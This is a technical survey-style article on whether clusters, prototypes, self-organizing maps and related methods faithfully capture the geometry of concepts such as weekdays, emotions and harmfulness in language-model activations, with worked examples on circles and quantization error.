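# Testing whether clusters and prototypes show the real geometry of a concept in a neural network

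## Concepts, prototypes and four meanings of "faithful"

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Most of this work now concerns large language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers treat these numbers as coordinates, so each activation is a point in that layer's activation space, which often has several thousand dimensions. They then study how the points are arranged, for example where points from sentences about Tuesday lie relative to points from sentences about Thursday.

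A concept here is a property that an input or output has, lacks or has to some degree, such as naming a day of the week, being a false statement or being a harmful request. Some researchers represent a concept by a single vector, while others use several reference points that an algorithm places among the activations. These points take little compute and make attractive plots, but it is harder to tell whether they reproduce a shape that the network really has, because the algorithms return reference points for any data, even data with no structure.

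### One direction per concept

The idea of representing a concept as a single vector came first. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to the 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector represented the change of gender. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues generalized this to the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

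The simplest recipe for a direction is a difference of class means. Collect activations for inputs that have the concept and for inputs that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The dot product of v with a new activation then scores how far the activation lies towards the positive class. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied this method to true and false statements in the LLaMA-2 models. Their directions classified statements from new data sets about as well as directions from trained classifiers did, and changing activations along Marks and Tegmark's directions had more effect on the model's answers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the same formula for several pairs of classes, including harmless and harmful, but groups the examples by the model's predicted labels instead of the correct ones.

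Some concepts may be represented almost entirely by one direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained for many kinds of harmful content had weight vectors that spanned a nearly one-dimensional subspace. A second set of classifiers, trained on the activations after that subspace was removed, also fell mostly along a line, with a single component holding at least 84 percent of the variance at every layer. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) also reports a concentrated signal, but its direction changes with the protocol (the prompt format and the way of reading out activations). Pooling directions from different protocols could therefore make differences caused by the measuring procedure look like several facets of harmful intent.

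The labels matter as much as the procedure. Lee and colleagues cite the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers were only 62 to 75 percent accurate when the labels were "white" and "black", but reached 99 percent when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about geometry is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and data set. This applies to reference points as well as directions.

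### Why anyone would use several prototypes

Some concepts do not fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week and the months arranged in calendar order around circles in the activations of the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Projecting such a circle onto a single direction flattens it. If Monday is at one end of the line, Tuesday and Sunday land on the same point, because they are each one step from Monday, on opposite sides. Two directions span a plane that contains the whole circle, but knowing the plane does not tell us where in it the activations lie.

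A prototype is a reference point in activation space that stands for the activations nearest to it. Often it is the mean of a class. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) uses "prototype" and "centroid" interchangeably, following a line of classifiers that label an input by comparing it with the mean of each class. Without class labels, an algorithm has to find the prototypes from the activations themselves.

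In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centroid and a few directions of internal variation. Neighbouring regions tended to have related meanings, and a broad theme such as emotions covered several of them. In Gemma the regions mostly formed around particular tokens, whereas in Llama they were mostly thematic. So the same method can produce prototypes that stand for different kinds of things in different networks.

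Emotions are another case where two descriptions can coexist. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each word and subtracted the mean across all emotions. K-means with ten clusters sorted the resulting vectors into recognisable groups, such as one for sadness and grief and another for anger and hostility. The same vectors also varied along two broad axes, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited, which accounted for 26 and 15 percent of the variance. The readable clusters are therefore consistent both with ten kinds of emotion in the model and with a continuous field that the algorithm cut into ten pieces.

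Researchers who favour the continuous account say that a concept's activations lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with few dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama's activations for ages, temperatures, days and colours and saw smooth curves and surfaces. They say in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has established whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

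Researchers commonly construct a manifold from prototypes by interpolating between them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to average the activations of all prompts whose correct answer is a given day, repeat for the other days, and run a smooth curve through the seven averages. The data determine the averages, but the points between them depend on the choice of curve. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) define the "continuous manifold assumption" as the assumption that these intermediate points also represent values of the concept. They tested it on the weekdays and found that it failed.

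Even correctly placed prototypes leave out a lot of information. Avidan and colleagues took an image model's activations for 1,000 image classes and assigned each image to the class whose centroid direction gave the largest dot product, which was right 85.5 percent of the time. They then randomly rotated each class's cloud of activations about its mean. This kept every prototype in place and every cloud as wide as before, but accuracy rose to 100 percent. The errors had come from the way each cloud stretched towards the centroids of rival classes, which a list of prototypes does not record.

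### How k-means and the self-organizing map place their prototypes

K-means starts from a chosen number K of prototypes at K starting positions, often data points picked at random. It then alternates two steps.

1. Assign every data point to its nearest prototype.
2. Move each prototype to the mean of the points assigned to it.

Neither step can increase the mean squared distance between the points and their nearest prototypes, which is a form of quantization error. The algorithm stops when the assignments no longer change. Every prototype is then the mean of its own points, but the arrangement may not have the lowest possible error. De Bodt, Cottrell and colleagues note in *On the use of self-organizing maps to accelerate vector quantization* that the error can have several local minima, and that the starting positions strongly affect which one the algorithm reaches.

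An online version takes the data one point at a time and moves the nearest prototype a fraction of the way towards each point. The fraction, α, shrinks during training.

Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organizing map (SOM) in 1982 as a model of how neural connections organise themselves. It adds a fixed grid, usually a chain or a flat sheet. Each prototype m_k belongs to one node k of the grid. The prototypes move in activation space during training, but the grid does not change. *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (Forest, Azzag and colleagues, 2020) describes the training loop as follows.

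1. Take a data point x.
2. Find its best-matching unit b, the node whose prototype lies nearest to x.
3. Update every prototype by the rule

m_k ← m_k + α h(b,k)(x − m_k)

Here α is again the step size. The neighbourhood function h(b,k) depends on the distance d between nodes b and k along the grid, not on the distance between their prototypes in activation space. A common choice is h = exp(−d²/T²), where T sets the reach of the neighbourhood. With α = 0.5 and T = 1, the best-matching prototype moves half of the way to x, its neighbours on the grid move 18 percent of the way, and prototypes two steps away on the grid move less than 1 percent. Prototypes of nodes that are close on the grid therefore keep moving towards the same data and tend to end up close together. Both α and T shrink during training.

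*Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (Cottrell, Fort and Pagès, 2007) reports a complete analysis only for one-dimensional data with the nodes in a line. For continuous data in more dimensions, the full algorithm does not even descend a single error function. No theorem guarantees that a map trained on activations with thousands of coordinates will come out in good order, so each map needs to be checked.

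Two special cases tie the methods together. First give the map a single node. That node is always the best match and h is always 1, so the rule shrinks to m ← m + α(x − m). Use the step size α = 1/t for the t-th data point, and m after t points is

m_t = ((t − 1) m_{t−1} + x_t) / t

which is exactly the running average of the data so far. Other schedules lead to the same place. If the data have mean μ, the expected step is α(μ − m), and it vanishes only at m = μ. The steps have to shrink slowly enough for m to get there from any starting point and fast enough for the jitter to die out; the usual conditions are that the sum of the α's is infinite and the sum of their squares finite. Hold α constant instead, and m hovers around the mean without settling. Train one such map on harmful requests and another on harmless ones, and the difference between the two prototypes is the difference-of-means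 direction. The single direction is thus what these methods give when K = 1 for each class.

In the other case, the map has many nodes but each node's neighbourhood contains only the node itself, so h(b,k) is 1 for k = b and 0 for every other node. Only the best-matching prototype moves, and the rule is online k-means. Cottrell and colleagues show that this version does descend an error function, the same one k-means reduces, which is the mean squared distance from each data point to its nearest prototype (up to a factor of one half).

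Practical training runs come close to this case at the end. De Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen note in *Statistical tools to assess the reliability of self-organizing maps* that users normally shrink the neighbourhood to nothing for the last iterations, so the finished map minimises the k-means error, at least locally. Its prototypes then lie where k-means might have put them. The map adds a grid that orders the prototypes, and this ordering formed in the early phase, when the neighbourhood was wide.

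### Four claims that can fail separately

Calling a set of prototypes "faithful" to a concept's geometry makes four claims, any one of which can fail while the other three hold. The SOM literature separates two of them. Forest and colleagues ask whether the prototypes approximate the distribution of the data and whether the map preserves neighbourhood relations. Interpretability adds two more because its data are activations that a network uses, and because someone has labelled those activations with a concept.

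**Coverage** is the claim that every activation has a prototype near it and every prototype lies near some activation. Suppose a researcher fits a SOM to the weekday ring and stops training while T is still large. Each prototype is then roughly an average over several neighbouring days, so the loop of prototypes shrinks towards the middle of the ring, where there are no activations. Only the prototypes' positions are wrong. The days still follow one another correctly around the loop, the loop comes only from the weekdays, and the network may well rely on the ring that the SOM was fitted to.

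**Arrangement** is the claim that the neighbour relations among the prototypes are right. If seven prototypes sit exactly on the seven day means but are joined in a chain that runs Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Saturday and so on, coverage is nearly perfect but the arrangement is wrong. Milder errors are common. De Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen list twists and folds among the known behaviour of SOMs, and a chain laid over a two-dimensional cloud has to fold to fill it. K-means has no grid, so its output implies no arrangement until an analyst supplies an order. Gupta and colleagues did so openly by fitting their curve through the day means in calendar order, so finding calendar order around that curve is not a discovery. *Manifold Steering* read each activation's position from its angle in the plane of greatest variation, without using the day names, so a correct order there would count as evidence.

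**Specificity** is the claim that the shape belongs to the concept it is named after. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of the smallest LLaMA-2 model for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. The points clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. Prototypes on those clusters would be useless as a map of truth, even though they would cover the data, have the right neighbours, and reflect information the model can hardly avoid using when it compares two numbers. Other confounds are harder to see. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that a language model gives to the text. When "not" is inserted into every statement, the correlation becomes −0.63. A shape found with the first set alone could therefore reflect how likely the text is rather than whether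 it is true.

**Use** is the claim that the network relies on the shape when it computes its output. Lee and colleagues treat this as logically separate from whether a representation has formed, and regard interventions as the way to test it. An intervention changes an activation during a run and records what happens to the output. Engels and colleagues cite a case where use fails. Hanna and colleagues had found the numbers from 0 to 100 laid out along a U-shaped curve inside a language model, but the curve played no causal role. Prototypes placed along that curve could still satisfy the other three claims.

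A network can also use only part of a fitted shape, as seems to be the case with the weekday ring. Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the fitted ring in equal steps. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also tested whether the arc between two days encodes the time of day, as earlier work had suggested. Moving along the arc had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, while an equally long move off the ring, in the direction that separates late from early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The positions of the seven days on the ring therefore matter to the output, but the arcs between them look like a product of the curve-fitting, at least at that depth. Close to the output layer, the same kind of movement changed the output more smoothly.

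### A circle with nothing to cluster

Activations from a real network make a poor first test of any measure, since nobody knows their true shape beforehand. A circle avoids the problem. Take points

x = (cos θ, sin θ)

with the angle θ spread evenly over the full 360 degrees, so that every point lies at distance 1 from the centre. To make them resemble activations, place the circle in a plane of a space with many more dimensions and set all other coordinates to zero. Then represent the points by K prototypes m_1, …, m_K, which k-means or a SOM has placed.

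Points spread evenly around a circle have a real shape but no clusters. They lie on a closed, one-dimensional curve, and a single number, the angle, locates each point. Rotating the circle by any angle leaves the distribution unchanged, so no point is a more natural cluster centre or edge than any other. K-means will still divide the points into K groups, with boundaries that depend on K and the starting positions. A measure that rewards those groups for being distinct is therefore rewarding divisions that the algorithm imposed on the data.

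This example resembles real cases. Seven evenly spaced prototypes on a circle are 51.4 degrees apart. In the weekday ring of Gupta and colleagues, neighbouring day means are between 44 and 60 degrees apart, and natural text fills seven clusters but leaves the arcs between them empty. An evenly filled circle divided into seven parts and a ring of seven separate clusters can therefore give almost the same prototypes.

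## Which prototype methods are in use, and what shape each assumes

Seven prototypes around a ring can be the centres of seven clusters, or they can be sample points on a circle, in which case eight or twenty would work just as well. Researchers usually choose between these readings based on the shape they assumed. Interpretability researchers have proposed at least six such shapes.

| Shape of the concept | What a prototype stands for | What extra prototypes add |
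|---|---|---|
| One direction | A degree of the concept | Finer steps along one line |
| Separate clusters | The centre of a group | Splits within groups |
| Closed curve | A sample point on the curve | A closer trace of the curve |
| Smooth surface | A sample point on the surface | A finer mesh |
| Cone or polytope | The axis of a cone, or the direction a flat wall faces | Walls that duplicate others |
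| Convex mixture | A corner, meaning an extreme example | Points that the corners can already reproduce |

K-means prototypes are averages, so they cannot sit at the outer edge of the data. For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are mixtures of the two extremes, K-means with K = 2 places its prototypes at 0.25 and 0.75. These are reasonable samples of the line but poor estimates of its ends.

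### Centroids as concepts

The simplest option is to treat every cluster as a concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) does this in one of its comparisons, using 1,000 k-means centroids for token activations and 50 for activations that summarise a whole input. It picks these numbers by looking for a bend in a plot of error against the number of centroids, called an elbow curve. The centroids have no names, so it pairs each labelled concept with the centroid that detects it best on validation data. With 1,000 candidates, some centroid may do fairly well by luck, so a good match is weak evidence that the network has a cluster for that concept.

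Prototypes can also be part of the network itself. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes small language models with 1,024 built-in prototypes, trained on simple stories. Adding a training term that pulls the prototypes towards the data raised a coverage score from 0.179 to 0.987. The models' prediction error barely changed, from 1.2435 to 1.2513, so good predictions don't show that the prototypes lie where the activations are.

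### Circles, and a test for features that cannot be split

A circle needs two dimensions, but so do two unrelated concepts that happen to share a plot. Engels and colleagues wanted to tell these cases apart. They allow any rotation and shift of the coordinates, then split the coordinates into two parts, a and b. A feature is reducible if some choice of rotation and shift satisfies either of these conditions:

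- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example.
- **Mixture:** for some share of the inputs b is constant and only a varies, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest. An example is a code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis.

A uniform distribution around a circle is irreducible. Knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the two are not independent, and they remain dependent however the circle is rotated. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no share of the inputs is one-dimensional. However, data that lies exactly at the corners of a heptagon fails the strict test, because a line through any two corners contains two sevenths of the data.

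Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the two conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, which is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie within a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from any one line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

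On an evenly filled circle, the best band contains about 22 percent of the points, and on seven exact corners it contains 29 percent. For the weekdays in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues measured 47.5 percent. Weakly active inputs probably explain part of the excess, because their points lie near the centre of the ring, where one band can contain many of them. A round Gaussian cloud with no structure would score only about 8 percent, which counts as better than a perfect circle, and only its separability index of zero shows that it lacks structure. Together, the two scores are good evidence that the weekday plane is not a pair of independent features, but much weaker evidence for a continuous ring over seven clusters, since the two shapes differ by only a few percentage points on the mixture index.

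Engels and colleagues searched for candidates in three steps, starting from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

1. Group the dictionary directions by the angles between them.
2. Rebuild each activation from the directions in one group, leaving out all the others.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and score the points in planes spanned by neighbouring components.

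Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. When Engels and colleagues combined the two scores differently, the months dropped to 105th. They also could not say whether other high-scoring groups were concepts they had failed to recognise. The ranking can therefore help narrow a search, but a high rank does not prove that a group is a meaningful concept.

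The days in these plots were at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. Engels and colleagues therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday" and looked at its layer 30 activations. Activations for late times on a day lay towards the next day on the ring, and those for early times lay towards the previous day. So activations can fall between the corners, at least for unusual phrases and close to the output. Gupta and colleagues found that the arcs hardly matter in an early layer of Llama, which is compatible with this result because the model and depth are different.

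Engels and colleagues also checked whether models use the circle. They posed 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", replaced the day's position on a fitted circle with another day's position, and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about the number expected from random guessing.

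### Curves and surfaces with a scale

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a concept as a metric space, meaning a set of possible values with a distance between any two. Years then form a line, hues form a circle, and an all-or-nothing concept is a single point. Their weaker hypothesis is that values and activations correspond one to one and continuously. If so, a line of values becomes an unbroken curve in activation space and a circle becomes a closed loop, and either can bend by any amount.

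The stronger hypothesis is about distance. It says that for nearby values, the cosine of the angle between two activations is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. If all activations have length one, then g(0) = 1 and

|x − x′|² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

Each short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step in the concept, and the same ratio holds for long paths because they are sums of short steps. Distances along the curve would then match distances in the concept, up to a choice of unit, but straight-line distances between far-apart prototypes may not.

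Modell and colleagues tested whether distances between GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999 match the time between those years. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured path lengths along the links. The order of the years along the path matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the path lengths did not match, because recent years lay further apart. When they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the path lengths matched the distances between the new values with a correlation of 0.99.

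On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910, and half of the curve lies after about 1970. Prototypes spaced evenly along the curve would give the last thirty years as many points as the first seventy. A measure that only checks order cannot distinguish this scale from the plain calendar, since both put the years in the same order. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the plain calendar had failed on the same activations, so a fairer test would use another model. If the release date sets the scale, the scale should shift for a model released later.

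A simple concept can take up many dimensions, plausibly because later layers read an activation largely through linear maps. A linear map can return only multiples of z if the network stores only the value z, but it can return any cubic function of z if the network also stores z² and z³ along other directions. But the stored values then trace a curve that winds through several dimensions, which a flat plot can hide. Modell and colleagues found that the weekday and month rings of Mistral 7B, which look fairly round in two dimensions, rise and fall along a third.

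If such a curve bends back on itself, one false link between stretches that are far apart along it creates a shortcut, which makes many of the distances measured along the curve far too small. Modell and colleagues say they often have to remove such links by hand. They also need a guess about the concept's own distances before they can start. The calendar supplies one for years or dates, but there is no agreed scale for emotions.

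A self-organising map (SOM) needs no distance scale, but it fixes the connections between its nodes in advance. An open chain of nodes suits a curve, a closed chain suits a ring, and a flat sheet suits a surface. *SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) proposes using the nodes of a SOM as several directions for refusal, meaning a model's declining of harmful requests. Its main text supports the fit with a PCA plot and the model's behaviour, but not with measures of map quality.

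### Walls, cones and corners

Some methods describe the border of a concept instead of the places where its activations lie. A polytope is a region enclosed by flat walls. Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, followed an earlier proposal by Chen and colleagues and defined the safe region as all points z with

φ_k · z ≤ ξ_k for every k

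Here φ_k is the direction that wall k faces and ξ_k sets its position. An activation counts as unsafe if it lies beyond at least one wall. Uehara and colleagues ran k-means on the unsafe examples and used the centroids, scaled to length one, as the walls' starting directions. This scaling keeps only the direction of each centroid, so the prototypes no longer represent locations. Training can then turn the walls further.

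When clusters were computed in the feature space of an SAE, two walls worked best for 12 of 14 harm categories in Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of roughly 95 to 99 percent. Uehara and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the boundary has a simple linear description. It does not show that harm has two parts, because a single direction, the obvious alternative, was never properly tested. Their rule picks the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. The standard score is undefined for a single cluster, so two is the smallest number this rule can pick. The search with random starting walls also began at two.

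Accuracy did not determine the shape either. For the terrorism category, 30 walls initialized from clusters of ordinary activations and two walls initialized from SAE clusters both reached 96.4 percent. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, two walls were sometimes clearly less accurate. In the child-abuse category, they reached 83.3 percent, compared with 93.1 percent for five walls initialized in random directions.

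Uehara and colleagues also tried cones, each with an axis, a tip and an opening angle. A cone whose sides make an angle of 90 degrees with its axis is a flat wall, and ordinary training kept widening the cones until they were flat. A staged schedule that fixed the axis first prevented this. The best version averaged 96.7 percent accuracy, about the same as flat walls. A classifier only has to get the border right where there are examples, so regions with quite different shapes can be equally accurate.

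Corners are the natural prototypes if activations are mixtures. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, an image model that represents each small patch of a picture as a token. They suggest that a token is a sum of several weighted averages, each taken over its own group of extreme points, or archetypes. For a patch showing a rabbit, one average might mix animals, another positions in the picture and a third depths. In symbols,

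x = Σ_i Σ_j z_ij a_ij, with z_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j z_ij = 1 for each active group i

where a_ij are the archetypes and z_ij their weights. Fel and colleagues call this a working hypothesis. It has some support in how the network is built. Each attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. But those vectors change with every input. The architecture alone therefore does not imply that the same few archetypes recur from picture to picture.

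The empirical support is also mixed. About ten archetypes per image reproduced the tokens as well as an SAE or better. This is encouraging, but an image has only 261 tokens, and fitting ten points to one image is easier than fitting a dictionary shared by all images. Fel and colleagues also found that straight lines between two tokens leave the region where tokens lie, whereas paths through neighbouring tokens stay close to it. This seems to conflict with the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is itself convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result is consistent with the hypothesis only if tokens lie on the faces of the region, as Fel and colleagues suppose, or if different tokens draw on different groups.

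Even if the hypothesis is true, the archetypes may be impossible to recover from one layer's activations because, as Fel and colleagues point out, the same region can usually be built in several ways. A regular hexagon, for example, is both the sum of two triangles, one upside down, and the sum of three line segments. The first description has two groups of three archetypes and the second has three groups of two, and sampling more points from the hexagon would not show which is correct. Fel and colleagues suggest looking for the missing information in the separate attention heads.

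### Mixtures of factor analyzers

The most developed prototype method for language models makes a weaker assumption about the overall shape. It is the mixture of factor analyzers, which Shafran and colleagues used to divide activation space into regions. For an activation in region k,

x = m_k + W_k z + ε

The centroid m_k is the prototype. W_k is a matrix whose columns are the directions in which the region stretches, ten of them in the large-scale runs. The ten coordinates in z follow a standard normal distribution, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate of the activation. The region then has covariance C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix that holds the noise variances. The density of all activations is

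p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x | m_k, C_k)

where N is the Gaussian density and π_k is the weight of region k. The share of this sum that comes from region k is the probability that x belongs to it.

K-means is the limiting case in which regions have no stretch directions, all regions have equal weight and the same noise, and that noise is equal in every direction and shrinks to zero. Each activation then belongs to its nearest centroid. With stretch directions, an activation can belong to a region whose centroid is not the nearest, because distance along those directions counts for less.

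This extra information can help where centroids alone are ambiguous. When k-means divides the evenly filled circle into seven regions, nearly all of the variation around each centroid runs along the circle, so fitting a single direction in each region removes about 99 percent of the remaining squared error. Seven round clusters with the same centroids would vary equally in every direction, so the fitted directions would tell the two cases apart.

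Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, 12 in total. They initialized the centroids with k-means on a sample of 4 million activations and the stretch directions at random. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centroids, directions, weights and noise together, maximizing the probability of 100 million activations from a large text collection. The mixtures with 32,000 regions had about 3,000 activations per region on average.

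On activations from Wikipedia text, k-means with the same number of centroids had 1.3 to 1.5 times the mean squared error of the fitted regions, so the local directions removed roughly a quarter to a third of the error. If the variation left around each centroid were spread evenly over thousands of dimensions, ten directions would remove well under 1 percent of it. The variation inside a region is therefore clearly concentrated, although far less than on the circle. Rotating the columns of W_k within the space they span leaves the density unchanged, so only that space, and not any individual column, is part of the fitted shape.

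The result also depends on the starting point. In a comparison by Shafran and colleagues, the average distance between two centroids after training was 108 with a k-means start, 144 with random data points and 72 with random vectors. The k-means start gave the best fit, but the twofold difference between runs means that distances between prototypes from a single run don't support strong conclusions.

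The choice of data also matters. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two models that process images and text together, with 8,192 regions per layer. They sampled equal numbers of image and text tokens because image tokens, which are about ten times as numerous, would otherwise dominate the map. They called a region mixed if neither kind of token made up 80 percent of it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the number of mixed regions rose from 0 in layer 8 to 472 in layer 29. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 464 to 61 and then recovered to 128. These trends held when Kachko and colleagues changed the number of regions and the threshold, which makes the trends more trustworthy than the position of any single centroid.

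### Do neighbouring regions share a theme?

If a concept spans more than one region, its prototypes should be close together. Shafran and colleagues checked this for 670 regions from their 8,000-component mixtures. For each region, they found the three others with the nearest centroids, collected typical text passages for all four, and asked a language model how many of the three neighbours shared the first region's theme. At least one neighbour matched in 61 percent of cases, at least two in 36 percent, and all three in 20 percent.

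Adding the three percentages gives an average of 1.17 matching neighbours out of three, so about 39 percent of all neighbour pairs shared a theme. If matches occurred independently at that rate, 23 percent of regions would have no matching neighbour and only 6 percent would have three. In the real data, 39 percent of regions have no matching neighbour, and the matches are more concentrated because some regions are in neighbourhoods with a common theme.

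Shafran and colleagues do not report how often the language model would find a common theme among regions picked at random. To produce the 61 percent by chance, random pairs would have to match about 27 percent of the time. That seems high for 8,000 regions, but it depends on how broad a theme the language model accepts. "Technical writing" or "punctuation" might count, and a few very common themes would also produce bunching by chance. Shafran and colleagues describe human checks of the language model's labels only for two other tasks, which were sorting regions into broad and narrow and describing their directions of variation.

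A simple control would be to show the judge the same 670 regions, each with three random regions in place of its neighbours, and compare the counts. A stricter version would pick random regions that contain similar kinds of tokens, in case neighbours match merely because they share common words. If the real counts stayed well above both controls, they would show that nearby centroids tend to have related meanings. They would still be little evidence of the larger shape, because neighbours can share a theme in a line, a ring, a sheet or a loose clump of clusters. Moving activations towards a centroid often steers the model's text, but that is evidence about use rather than shape.

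## Quantization error and the distance it depends on

A prototype can share a theme with its neighbours, or steer a model's text, and still lie far from the activations it stands for. Quantization error measures that distance. Write m(x) for the prototype nearest to a data point x, and average over all N points. Two versions are common:

mean distance = (1/N) Σ |x − m(x)|

E = (1/N) Σ |x − m(x)|²

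Forest and colleagues use the mean distance. K-means minimises the squared error E, and de Bodt and colleagues use the sum of the same squared distances. Squaring gives distant points more weight. If 99 points lie at distance 1 from their prototypes and one lies at distance 10, the mean distance is 1.09 but E is 1.99.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without a scale. The natural scale is the total variance E₁, the squared error of a single prototype at the data mean. The share of variance explained is then 1 − E/E₁.

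Quantization error tests whether every activation has a prototype near it, which is only half of coverage. It does not test whether every prototype has activations near it, because a prototype in empty space does not increase the error. The error is also an average, so a small group of activations can be far from every prototype and barely raise it. If 1 percent of the prompts form a group at squared distance 4 from the nearest prototype, they add only 0.04 to E.

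The formula does not include how the prototypes are arranged on the grid, and a map with a lower error can be less orderly. Amos (2026), in *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps*, trained SOMs on 26.9 million medical articles, each described by its subject headings. In one comparison with 1,024 nodes, a bell-shaped neighbourhood gave an error of 0.489, and a neighbourhood built from repeated box-shaped averages gave 0.529. But with the bell-shaped neighbourhood, the two prototypes nearest to an article were not neighbours on the grid for 15 percent of articles, compared with about 1 percent with the other neighbourhood.

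### More prototypes always help

The lowest achievable quantization error cannot rise as the number of prototypes, K, increases. If we add a prototype anywhere to the best set of K, each data point either keeps its old nearest prototype or gets a closer one, so no distance grows. The best set of K + 1 prototypes is at least as good as this enlarged set. The lowest error reaches zero when every distinct data point has its own prototype. A single run of k-means can still give a higher error at a larger K if it stops at a poor local minimum instead of finding the best set.

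How fast the error falls depends on the dimension of the shape. Divide a d-dimensional manifold of volume V into K equal cells. Each cell has volume V/K, so its width is roughly (V/K)^(1/d), and squared distances inside it scale with the square of the width:

E ∝ K^(−2/d)

Doubling K therefore cuts the squared error by 75 percent on a curve, 50 percent on a surface, 13 percent in ten dimensions, and 1.4 percent in a hundred dimensions.

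Paul Zador worked out the exact limit for data that fill ordinary d-dimensional space. Canas, Poggio and Rosasco (2012), in *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, give the matching result for a smooth manifold inside a larger space. If p is the density of the data along the manifold, then as K grows

E · K^(2/d) → C (∫ p^(d/(d+2)))^((d+2)/d)

where C depends only on d. The d here is the dimension of the manifold. The number of coordinates in activation space does not appear. Strictly, the limit holds for prototypes that have to lie on the manifold. K-means prototypes can leave it, so for them the right-hand side is an upper bound.

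The exponent d/(d+2) also determines how densely the best prototypes are placed. On a curve it equals 1/3, so a stretch where the data are eight times as dense gets only twice as many prototypes per unit of length. The spacing of prototypes is therefore a poor guide to where the activations concentrate.

### A circle against a shapeless line

The evenly filled circle of radius 1 has an exact answer. K prototypes divide it into K equal arcs, each reaching an angle a = π/K to either side of its midpoint. The mean of such an arc lies at distance sin(a)/a from the centre. For points of length 1, the mean squared distance to their own mean is 1 minus the squared length of that mean, so

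E = 1 − (sin(π/K) / (π/K))²

*Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* (2018) gives the same formula and identifies this arrangement as the best. For large K the error is close to π²/(3K²), so it falls as K^(−2), the rate for a curve.

A one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 has the same total variance as the previous distribution, so their errors can be compared directly. Its points form a single heap along a line, with no clusters or bends. With two prototypes, each is the mean of one half of the heap, ±0.798, and the squared error is 1 − 2/π. For larger K, every prototype must be the mean of the values nearest to it, and every boundary must lie halfway between two neighboring prototypes. These two conditions must be solved together, and Vicentino (2026) uses them in *PolarQuant* to compress the weights of language models. *Joint Quantizer Optimization based on Neural Quantizer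 for Sum-Product Decoder* (2018) reports a solution of about ±0.45 and ±1.51 for K = 4.

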